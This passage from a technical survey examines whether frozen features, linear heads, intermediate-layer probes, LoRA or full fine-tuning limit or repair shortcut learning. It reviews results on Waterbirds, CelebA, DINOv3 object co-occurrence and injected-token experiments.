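Project and Probe still needs new labels, but for classes rather than groups. The other methods differ mainly in whether they use group labels to choose their settings.

| Method | Backbone | What replaces the group label in training | Use of group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapting | off-the-shelf | errors of zero-shot classification or clustering | yes |
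| Feature recalibration | CLIP, with only its projection layer trained | errors of an ERM projection layer | yes |
| PPA | off-the-shelf | errors of a biased probe | yes, except on one dataset |
| BAP | trained on composites, then frozen | knowledge that the shortcut is the background | impossible at 100 percent matching, for lack of minority examples |
| NeuronTune | fine-tuned, then frozen | coordinates linked to errors | no |

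Tuning contrastive adapting included choosing how to find the errors. PPA depends less on tuning. Its theory suggests $\tau = 1$, and using that value instead of the best one lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on MetaShift, and did not lower it on CelebA. But Zhu and colleagues used group labels to decide when to stop training.

The exception for PPA is BAR, a dataset of six actions usually shown in typical locations, such as climbing on a rock wall. It has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues used the model from the end of training. With ResNet-50, PPA had a worst-group accuracy of 76.8 percent, compared with 74.4 for zero-shot classification and 54.9 for an ERM probe. With ViT-L/14, it had 91.5 percent, compared with 81.7 and 89.0. All six figures match whole numbers of correct classifications among the 82 test photographs of people throwing something.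 If that was the worst group each time, PPA classified only two more photographs correctly than the better of the two simple methods with either backbone.

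## When are the frozen features themselves the limit?

The repairs described so far change the head or its training examples, so they can work only if some head on the frozen embeddings gets every group right. On MultiNLI with off-the-shelf BERT, a linear head trained on balanced groups did little better than guessing. The embeddings therefore did not suit a linear head, but the reason is unclear from this result.

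The embedding may lack the core feature, or encode it in a form that a linear head cannot decode. It may also entangle the core feature with the spurious one, so that a head cannot use one without the other. A nonlinear head may be enough when the core feature is present but not linearly decodable, but a missing feature requires another layer, another backbone or further training of the backbone.

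### How to tell the cases apart

Let $c$ be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let $s$ be 1 on water and −1 on land.

If the embedding contains only $s$, the core feature is absent. The backbone has discarded the bird, and no head can restore it.

If the embedding contains $s$ and the product $cs$, the bird type $c$ can still be recovered by multiplying the two. But the four groups lie on the corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners, so every straight line misclassifies at least one group. A small nonlinear network can classify all four.

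If the embedding contains only the sum $c + 2s$, the two features are entangled. A waterbird on water gets 3, a landbird on water 1, a waterbird on land −1 and a landbird on land −3. A threshold of 2 separates the birds on water and a threshold of −2 separates those on land, but no single threshold works for both. A nonlinear head could learn the alternating pattern, though a little noise would blur it because neighboring values belong to opposite classes. If another coordinate contained $s$ alone, a linear head could subtract $2s$ and recover $c$. Entanglement therefore limits a linear head only when the head can't use other coordinates to cancel the background.

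| Core feature | Linear head, balanced groups | Nonlinear head, balanced groups | Linear head on one background at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable | works | works | works |
| Absent | fails | fails | fails |
| Present, not linearly readable | fails | works | may work |
| Entangled | fails | works if there is little noise | works, with different thresholds |

The balanced data are essential because a probe trained on unbalanced data can fail even when the embeddings contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues decoded that feature from networks with zero worst-group accuracy. A single failed linear head also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Holstege and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy just by rescaling the embeddings, so some failures come from the scale of the features.

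Success can mislead too, since a flexible head with plenty of data may learn much of the task by itself. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), a study of how well language models represent who did what to whom, controls for this with a backbone whose weights are random. It trains the same parts on top of the random backbone and the pretrained one, and computes

$$\frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

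where each $F$ is a score on the task and "full" means full fine-tuning. A value near 0 means that the pretrained backbone adds nothing over a random one, and a value near 1 means that the frozen features are about as good as fine-tuned ones. To diagnose a shortcut, one would use worst-group accuracy as the score and train all three models on balanced data. Otherwise the fine-tuned model could rely on the shortcut as well.

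### DINOv3 and objects in unusual company

*Stranger Things*, by Gairola, Xie and colleagues, provides the best direct comparison of frozen and fine-tuned features. It studies the shortcut of recognizing an object by the other objects that usually appear near it. A classifier that has seen many toasters next to microwaves, for example, may fail to recognize a toaster next to a giraffe.

They measured how typical a pair is from COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs labeled with 80 kinds of object. If $p(i)$ is the share of photographs containing object $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share containing both, the score is

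$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The score is positive for pairs that appear together more often than expected by chance and negative for pairs that appear together less often. If two objects each appear in 1 percent of photographs, they would appear together in 0.01 percent by chance. The score is 0.33 if they appear together in 0.1 percent and −0.2 if they appear together in 0.001 percent.

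Photographs of unusual combinations, such as a toaster with a giraffe, are rare, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 test scenes with an image model. Each scene has a main object and up to five others, chosen to be either typical or atypical for it. When the main object is alone, only the background differs. The classifier predicts whether each of the 80 categories is present, using a probability of at least 0.5 as the threshold. The score is F1, $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of objects correctly found, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $FN$ the number of missed objects. The gap is the score on typical scenes minus the score on atypical ones, averaged over scenes with zero to four other objects.

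One study trained a linear probe on a frozen DINOv3 ViT-B/16 and also fine-tuned the whole model with the same kind of linear head. It repeated both with cut-out objects pasted into the training photographs. One procedure, XPaste, chooses the pasted objects without regard to the scene. The study's addition, anchor-atypicality sampling (AAS), favors objects that rarely appear with the largest object in the photograph. AAS is about six times as likely to paste an object that never appears with the largest object as one that appears with it as often as chance predicts.

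| Training photographs | Backbone | Typical scenes | Atypical scenes | Gap | Objects never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | frozen | 63.5 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 38.9 |
| Ordinary | fine-tuned | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| XPaste | frozen | 75.4 | 67.3 | 8.1 | 67.9 |
| XPaste | fine-tuned | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| XPaste with AAS | frozen | 74.1 | 68.1 | 6.0 | 70.1 |
| XPaste with AAS | fine-tuned | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

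With ordinary photographs, fine-tuning the backbone hardly narrows the gap. Changing the photographs without changing the backbone removes two thirds to three quarters of the probe's gap, so most of that gap came from what the head learned. Fine-tuning eliminates the remaining six to eight points, and only those are evidence of a limit in the features.

Gairola and colleagues suggest that the frozen features contain associations between objects that a linear head cannot separate, which would be entanglement. But they did not test a nonlinear head on the same embeddings, so the objects may instead be present in a form that a linear head can't read. The objects are unlikely to be absent altogether, given how much the probe improved.

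The scores on objects never seen together overstate the role of context. Under XPaste, fine-tuning leads the frozen probe by 27 points on these scenes, but it also leads by 18 points on typical ones, so the probe is worse at classifying the generated scenes in general. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also lower the probe's scores, because a head can rank the right objects highest and still give them probabilities below the threshold.

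The comparison with AAS is not exact because the fine-tuned model also trained on 7,805 generated scenes from the same pipeline as the test scenes, and its final weights are an average with those of the XPaste model. The probe received only the pasted objects throughout its training. The XPaste rows avoid this difference and lead to the same conclusion. Each probe result comes from a single run, but an effect of nearly nine points is much larger than the variation between runs of the fine-tuned AAS model (standard deviation at most 0.5).

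Flaws in the generated images don't seem to explain the gaps. In an earlier version of the test set, volunteers named the main object in 98.3 percent of scenes where it was alone and 97.3 percent of scenes with objects never seen together. The accuracy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary photographs fell from 98.0 to 67.0 percent on the same images.

Fine-tuning has so far nearly eliminated the gap only on generated scenes, and the effects on real photographs are much smaller. On COCO's test photographs, XPaste narrowed the probe's gap from 8.6 to 5.9 points and the fine-tuned model's from 5.5 to 4.1. On Objects365, another photograph collection, the fine-tuned model's gap did not shrink (13.8 points with ordinary training and 14.2 with XPaste), while the probe's fell from 18.0 to 15.3.

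### Biases inherited from pretraining

Meta pretrained DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion images without labels, so the model can't have learned a shortcut to any label during pretraining, but its features can still reflect which objects tend to appear together. Each generation of DINO used more pretraining data, and the ordinary probe's gap widened each time, as noted earlier. The models were the same size, but their training methods also differed, so data alone may not explain the increase. *Stranger Things* also reports a zero-shot gap of 10.8 points for CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction pretrained on two billion.

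This makes sense if the additional photographs repeat the same pairings, since more photographs of toasters in kitchens won't help a model recognize a toaster in a field. Larger models pretrained on the same data did do better. From the smallest DINOv3 model to one of the largest, the probe's gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points and its score on objects never seen together rose from 19.0 to 52.8. OpenCLIP's gap fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points, with little improvement among the largest models.

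For image-and-text models, inherited correlations also affect debiasing methods that rely on text. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) traces the failures of frozen CLIP-style features to both pretraining and task data. Its hardest test is UrbanCars, in which city cars and country cars usually appear with a matching background and second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Methods that asked a language model to name the spurious attribute did worse there than an ordinary linear classifier. Giving them the correct descriptions did not close the gap, so misnaming the attribute was not the only cause.

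The embeddings may still have contained enough information. The paper's own method learns a linear transformation, which adds no information to the frozen embeddings. The transformation pushes apart similar-looking examples of different classes and keeps each class together. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age correlates with gender, the method overtook those based on text prompts as the number of training examples that contradict this correlation grew. Text prompts can identify the spurious direction poorly even where it can be learned from labeled examples.

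### What can pretraining repair?

Better pretraining should help most when the test data contain something new. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes *out-of-support* shifts, whose inputs could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, from *in-support* shifts, which only change how common familiar inputs are. Nighttime photographs are out-of-support for a model trained on daytime ones, while waterbirds on land are in-support if some appear in training.

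Their theorem concerns logistic regression trained by gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which pretraining could supply. If the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ and the loss has a minimum, training ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input, and training never changes it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this part lay along the axis that the training data did not cover. When both birds and backgrounds vary in the training set, the data determine the weights on both, so a better starting point does not change the final weights.

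To test this on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its performance on unshifted data. The prediction comes from models trained without pretraining, whose accuracies on the two kinds of data lie close to a line. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness when a color tint was correlated with the class in training but not in testing, or when class frequencies changed. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images had a tint that never appeared in training or were upside down.

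The pattern was mostly the same for natural shifts. Among 55 pretrained models, the largest gain on ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet, was 1.8 percentage points. On sketches and artistic renditions, the gains were much larger for images unlike anything in ImageNet than for images that could plausibly be ImageNet photographs.

These experiments used full fine-tuning, and the theorem takes the inputs as given. A better frozen backbone changes the inputs to the head, so it can help with a spurious correlation too. On Waterbirds, the choice of backbone alone determined whether a probe beat zero-shot classification or did far worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present their result as a rule of thumb, and cite work on language tasks where pretrained models generalize better from the few examples that contradict a shortcut.

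If pretraining and balancing correct different errors, combining them should help. The researchers tested this by measuring worst-region accuracy on satellite images taken years after the training data. CLIP pretraining and last-layer retraining on data balanced across regions each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

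### Last-layer retraining on skin lesions

An experiment on photographs of skin lesions shows how hard it is to tell from group accuracies whether the frozen features are the limit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting to images in which a colored patch was a spurious cue. In the training data, 46 percent of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones have a patch stuck to the skin beside them. They pasted patches into some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing. The backbone was a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on the biased data and then froze.

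| Group | Original head | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which the original head was least accurate, and accuracy on that group rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent after retraining. Under the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, and worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7 percent.

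It isn't clear that the patches caused the original errors on malignant lesions. Pasting a patch next to a malignant lesion did not lower the original head's accuracy, as it should have if the head associated patches with benign lesions. The training set also had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Retraining on equal numbers of each would make the head classify more lesions as malignant, whether or not it changed the head's reliance on patches. This is consistent with accuracy rising on malignant lesions and falling on benign ones.

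After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted, and pasted patches may look different from photographed ones, so the new head could have learned to tell the two kinds apart. The validation set had only 60 images per group, so noise in fitting the head may also have contributed.

Le and colleagues provide more direct evidence about entanglement by mapping which parts of an image activated individual coordinates of the embedding. Some coordinates responded only to the lesion and others only to patches or irrelevant areas, and retraining set many of the latter to zero. But it kept some that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Subtracting another coordinate would not easily correct these, because they carry no lesion signal when a patch is present.

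This evidence comes from selected examples, and Le and colleagues warn that activation maps can be inaccurate. A mixed coordinate doesn't prove that the whole embedding is entangled, since the lesion may be readable from other coordinates. Le and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the features or in the logistic regression that selects them. Repeating the test with a nonlinear head and more balanced images would help distinguish the two.

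### Do earlier layers keep what the last one loses?

A feature missing from the final embedding may still exist earlier in the network. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer of frozen networks and compared the best earlier layer with the usual last one. Before being frozen, the networks had been either fine-tuned on each task's data or trained on it from the start.

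When trained on many examples from the shifted data, classifiers using an earlier layer of a ResNet were more accurate than those using the last layer, by 16.8 points on digits with a misleading color and 6.3 points on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious attributes. With vision transformers, using an earlier layer changed accuracy much less, by −0.2 to 1.3 points on three datasets. Nonlinear classifiers gave similar results, which is evidence against the idea that the last layer contains the same information in a form that a linear head can't use.

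On CelebA, a classifier on an earlier layer scored about 20 points higher than one on the last layer, even when it was trained only on the original biased data. The last layer's embeddings of that data may be unrepresentative because the network has already been fitted to it. Choosing the layer still required validation examples from the shifted distribution.

It is less clear that using all layers at once helps. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) joined the outputs of every layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 into one vector. They selected the most useful features using balanced data and a penalty that favors few features, then trained a new linear head on the selected features. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

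| Dataset | Last layer only | Selected from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |

The gain on skin lesions is about as large as the variation between runs, and performance on Waterbirds got worse. Most selected features came from the later layers, but more came from early layers when the selection used unbalanced data, which Hameed and colleagues attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. Earlier layers offer more shortcuts as well as more information about the core feature.

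With off-the-shelf backbones, the final layer can also be the wrong one to probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. They tested eight outputs in each transformer block, including the block's own output, which researchers usually probe. Probing the best location improved accuracy by up to ten points, with larger gains on datasets where ordinary probes did badly. For DINOv3, probing the best location instead of the final output raised accuracy on simple drawings by 7.0 points, from 61.0 percent, but made no difference on pet photographs.

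When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the advantage of the best probe location over the final features grew with the severity of the corruption, and the best location moved to earlier layers. Models with more pretraining gained less. Probing at the best location cut the error by 15.7 percent for supervised vision transformers and 7.6 percent for DINOv3, which suggests that the final features of newer models omit less information that a probe could use.

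Odonnat and colleagues picked these locations by test accuracy, so the gains are upper bounds. Always probing the hidden activations of the last block's feedforward network recovered 42 percent of those gains on average. These activations usually have more coordinates than the block's output, so the probe has more weights, which may explain part of the improvement. They measured average accuracy, and a location that improves it may not improve accuracy on the worst group.

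### When does fine-tuning repair features and when does it damage them?

Fine-tuning closed the remaining gap for DINOv3, but in many of the dataset shifts described earlier, it distorted the features enough to make the model less accurate than a frozen probe. Both results are possible because fine-tuning changes the features to fit its training data. If those data contain the shortcut, fine-tuning is unlikely to remove it from the features or to improve the core feature.

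*Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training on biased data learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the spurious one. When the core feature is noisier, the trained features can be worse than the pretrained ones, even with a new last layer fitted to data without the correlation. The new last layer also has difficulty amplifying a core feature that makes up only a small part of the embedding. A bird's appearance is a fairly clean guide to its class, which may be why fine-tuning on the biased Waterbirds data still improved the features. The appearance of a skin lesion is a noisier guide to cancer, so freezing the pretrained backbone could be safer there.

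Fine-tuning on very few examples can improve robustness if those examples break the spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women from CelebA and made a copy of each, changing only the hair color, so that gender, age and hairstyle could not predict the label. A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on only 64 of these images had high accuracy and was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also did well on men, whom it had not seen during fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. Editing the photographs also worked better than choosing equal numbers from each group.

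Removing the misleading context is not enough. In another experiment, *Stranger Things* took training photographs with exactly two kinds of object and erased one kind. Fine-tuning DINOv3 on these images reduced the gap only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the score on objects never seen together fell slightly. Erasing objects can give the model images of a toaster alone, but not of a toaster beside a giraffe. Pasting in other objects provides such examples.

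Even with the right training data, a fine-tuned model can score lower than a probe on a frozen backbone when the photographs come from another source. On Objects365, the DINOv3 probe trained with XPaste scored 47.0 on typical scenes and 31.7 on atypical ones, compared with 43.8 and 29.7 for the fine-tuned model. On generated scenes with objects never seen together, the same fine-tuned model scored 27 points higher than the probe. The training recipes differ, so freezing may not be the only reason the probe did better on Objects365.

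## Do adapters inside the network do better than heads on top?

Full fine-tuning can repair features that limit a head, but it can also distort them. Adapters inside the network are a compromise, because they change the features but leave the pretrained weights frozen. So far they have not been consistently more robust than heads on top or full fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, because researchers have rarely tested all three methods on the same group-shift data.

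### How bottleneck adapters and LoRA work

A *bottleneck adapter* is a two-matrix network like the adapters on top of embeddings, but it sits between the model's layers. If $h$ is the output of one layer, the next layer receives

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

The formula keeps $h$ because the next frozen layer was trained on unadapted outputs. If $W_{\text{up}}$ starts near zero, training begins from the pretrained model. With a width of 1,024 and a bottleneck of 64, the two matrices contain 131,072 weights.

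*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) changes a layer's weight matrix instead. As Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, describe it, a frozen matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + BA, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}, \; B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. Users typically apply LoRA to matrices in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. In the vision transformer ViT-L, one such matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together have 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536, or 6.25 percent as many. At rank 1 they have 2,048, the same number as a two-class linear probe on 1,024-number embeddings.

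After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$, so the adapted model takes no longer to run than the original. LoRA also saves memory during training, since full fine-tuning has to store gradients for every weight, which takes 130 gigabytes for the language model Llama-2 70B. But every training step runs the whole network, so the user needs the model's weights and can't save compute by reusing stored embeddings.

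A low-rank update can change only a few directions, but it can change them by any amount. As before, let $c$ stand for the bird and $s$ for the background, each either 1 or −1. Suppose a layer receives both numbers and has frozen weights $(0, 1)$, so it outputs only $s$. No head on top can recover the bird. Adding the rank-1 update $(1, -1)$ to the weights changes the output to $c$. Adding $(0, 4)$, which is also rank 1, changes it to $5s$ and makes the shortcut five times as large.

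The data determine which of these is favored by training. If every training bird is on the matching background, then $c = s$ in every photograph. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so nothing in the data favors the bird over the background. With balanced groups, the classifier can become accurate only through an update that makes it use the bird.

Changing the features helped in font recognition. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) trained classifiers for 394 fonts, and the linear probe leveled off at a much lower accuracy than the adapted models. On an index of error severity, where random guessing scores 1, the probe scored 0.479 and full fine-tuning scored 0.028. LoRA's score was about a quarter of full fine-tuning's. The experiment did not involve group shift, so it doesn't show whether the worst group would also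 benefit.

### LoRA on the standard benchmarks

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) compared rank-16 LoRA on a ViT-B/16 with FVAE-LoRA, a variant meant to separate useful information from the rest. FVAE-LoRA replaces $A$ with a small encoder that produces two codes. One code feeds into $B$ and so affects the classification, while the other only helps reconstruct the layer's input. Animals is a dataset of four kinds of animal with typical backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent with its variation between runs, and average accuracy in brackets.

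| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | FVAE-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 54.8 ± 8.1 (88.2) | 62.0 ± 4.8 (89.6) |
| Waterbirds | 75.5 ± 0.9 (90.4) | 75.9 ± 3.7 (91.0) |
| CelebA | 40.0 ± 3.5 (96.1) | 43.3 ± 6.7 (95.8) |

Ordinary LoRA clearly learns the shortcut on CelebA, where its robustness gap is 56 points. The paper reports consistently better worst-group accuracy for the variant, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On CelebA, the difference amounts to six of the 180 blond men in the test set.

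The comparison includes neither a head nor full fine-tuning. In other studies, a head on a frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet reached 26.3 percent on CelebA, and a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 46.9 percent. LoRA's result falls between these two, but the models and training settings differ too much to rank the three methods.

### Injected words and the effect of rank

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created a shortcut by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of one class. They trained LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 on language models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

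In one test, every training text of one class contained a single inserted date, and a date was then inserted into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0 when the date had gone with class 0 in training, and 24,488 to class 1 when it had gone with class 1. The test set appears to be IMDB, a collection of film reviews with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. If so, accuracy on the class trained without the date was at most 2.5 percent in the first case and 4.1 percent in the second. The date perfectly predicted the class in training, as the background would in a version of Waterbirds where every bird appeared on its matching background.

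For most experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues instead report the accuracy on test texts with the insertions minus the accuracy on clean ones. The insertions go with the same class as in training, so a large gap means that the model benefits from the shortcut or makes mistakes without it. The gap can't exceed the error rate on clean texts, so a model with 96 percent accuracy on those texts can have a gap of at most 4 points, even if it would rely heavily on a misleading date.

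The effect of rank depended on how much text was inserted. With one token (a word or part of a word) inserted in half of the affected texts, the gap for the smallest model tested on IMDB grew with rank. When the insertions made up 10 percent of each affected text, the gap shrank from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

Neither trend is universal. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends this work, reports results for a 335-million-parameter model with one inserted token. As rank increased from 1 to 64, the gap rose from 0.7 to 3.0 points for country names and from 0.7 to 2.8 for HTML tags, but fell from 4.2 to 3.6 for dates. With heavy insertion, higher rank sometimes widened the gap on other datasets. For example, the gap for OpenELM-3B on multiple-choice questions rose from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

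Much of the apparent benefit of a higher rank under heavy insertion may come from short training. After 500 steps, the gap was 20.1 points at rank 1 and 7.0 at rank 64. The gap at rank 1 fell to 7.0 after 5,000 steps and 5.3 after 30,000, while the gap at rank 64 fell to 4.3 and stayed there. Longer training therefore reduced the advantage of rank 64 from 13 points to one, although it didn't remove the problem, as Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude.

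The thesis explains the rank effects by the number of embedding directions needed to use the shortcut or understand the text. An inserted token shifts the embedding in roughly the same direction each time, so a rank-1 update can already exploit it, whereas understanding a review takes several directions. Under heavy insertion, the model learns the shortcut early, the shortcut's gradient fades, and any spare rank helps with the text itself. Under light insertion, the shortcut already keeps the loss low, so there is little reason to use the spare rank for meaning. This explains why more rank might not help under light insertion, but not why it would hurt, since rank 1 supposedly captures the shortcut already. Mateos Salles does not present the argument as a proof.

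If a shortcut does occupy a single direction, training can avoid it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) first trains LoRA normally and extracts one suspected spurious direction from each adapted matrix. It then discards that LoRA and trains a new one, removing the part of every update that lies along those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, this removes at most a share of the useful update proportional to $1/\sqrt{r_T}$, where $r_T$ is the number of directions the task uses. A task that uses only one or two directions could therefore lose much of its useful update.

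### A head and LoRA on the same images

Mateos Salles also trained a linear probe and LoRA on CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, using CIFAR-10 photographs with a different patch added for each class. The table gives accuracy on test images with the matching patch minus accuracy on images without patches, in percentage points.

| Training images with a patch | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Linear probe |
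|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 77.2 | 87.8 | 16.7 |

When some training images had no patch, the probe's gap was slightly larger than LoRA's, perhaps only because the probe made more errors on clean images, which left more room for the patch to help. When every training image had a patch, LoRA did far worse. Its gap of 87.8 points means that its accuracy on clean images was at most 12.2 percent, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

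A likely reason is that the probe can use the patch only as strongly as the frozen embedding represents it, whereas LoRA can change the encoder to make the patch dominate. This result is the best evidence that adapters inside the network can make a model rely more heavily on a shortcut than a head can. But the patches never contradicted the label in training or testing, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a misleading patch would determine the prediction.

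The shortcut had almost no effect when Mateos Salles trained the whole CLIP model with LoRA to match images to class captions. Even with patches on all images of the affected class, the gap was usually under a tenth of a point. The thesis attributes this to the captions, which don't mention the patch and so anchor the image embeddings. However, if a patch always appears with one caption, the model can still lower the matching loss by moving patched images towards that caption. Part of the reason may be that CLIP starts with a good zero-shot classifier for these objects, which leaves less for the shortcut to improve.

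### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The thesis has a few full fine-tuning results for the injected words. The table compares their gaps on IMDB, in percentage points, with LoRA's under heavy insertion.

| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| OpenELM-270M | 18.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Arctic-embed-l (335 million) | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
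| OpenELM-3B | 8.6 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

Full fine-tuning has a smaller gap than rank-64 LoRA on two models and a larger gap on three. The thesis doesn't specify how many tokens the full fine-tuning runs used, so these differences may not be due to the method.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning both gave unstable predictions after shortcut cues were removed. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) finds LoRA generally more robust than full fine-tuning to triggers that an attacker plants in the training data. As noted earlier, full fine-tuning did about as well as a head in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but better in *Stranger Things*.

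### Differences between groups of people

Ding and colleagues tested whether LoRA treats groups of people less equally than full fine-tuning does. They had reason to expect this because LoRA limits what a model can fit, as do pruning and training with privacy protections, which can both hurt minority groups. They used two vision models and two 7-billion-parameter language models. The tasks included predicting gender and age from faces, with race as the group, and detecting hate speech aimed at different groups.

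LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance and was consistently similar in worst-group accuracy. There were exceptions on the smaller vision model, ViT-Base, where LoRA was less accurate at predicting the age of Black people. This difference disappeared with a stronger model, Swin-v2-Large. On gender prediction with ViT-Base, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning by a measure that counted both kinds of error, but equally fair by one that counted only how often the model predicted "female".

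Ding and colleagues varied LoRA's rank on ViT-Base from 0 to 768, the model's full width, and found no noticeable effect on accuracy or fairness in gender prediction. Rank 0 presumably trains only the head. If so, the head alone did about as well as LoRA on this task.

These groups were not constructed around a shortcut, so the results are less informative about spurious correlations than about ordinary differences between groups. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing a shortcut by training models to translate Turkish sentences, which do not specify gender, into English with stereotyped pronouns. The models learned the stereotypes under both methods. The bias was about equal for Mistral 7B and weaker under LoRA for Llama-2 7B. When the training translations were balanced, the models produced balanced pronouns under both methods.

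*FairLoRA* (2024) repeated the comparison on GeoDE, a collection of object photographs from different parts of the world, and also found no systematic disadvantage for LoRA, even at the lowest rank tested. Results varied by model and measure, and CLIP became both more accurate and fairer with LoRA.

### Dataset shift

LoRA outperforms full fine-tuning most clearly in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, where the task is to mark the manipulated parts of an image. Both methods used the same small decoder on top of DINOv3. The table gives pixel-level F1, averaged over four test sets for the large training mix and five for the small training set.

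| Training data | Backbone | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mix of sources | ViT-S | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.630 |
| Large mix of sources | ViT-B | 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Large mix of sources | ViT-L | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.826 |
| 5,123 images from one source | ViT-S | 0.460 | 0.502 | 0.221 |
| 5,123 images from one source | ViT-B | 0.350 | 0.613 | 0.110 |
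| 5,123 images from one source | ViT-L | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.681 |

LoRA leads in every row, by 9 points with ViT-L and the small training set. On IMD2020, the test set meant to be furthest from those training images, rank-64 LoRA scored 0.641 and full fine-tuning scored 0.499. The paper concludes that LoRA preserves pretrained features that full fine-tuning overwrites. This fits the theory of feature distortion, but the paper didn't test the decoder on a fully frozen backbone, so it isn't clear how much LoRA itself contributed. At rank 32 on ViT-L, about 5.9 million of the 9.1 million trained weights were in the decoder, judging by the sizes of its layers.

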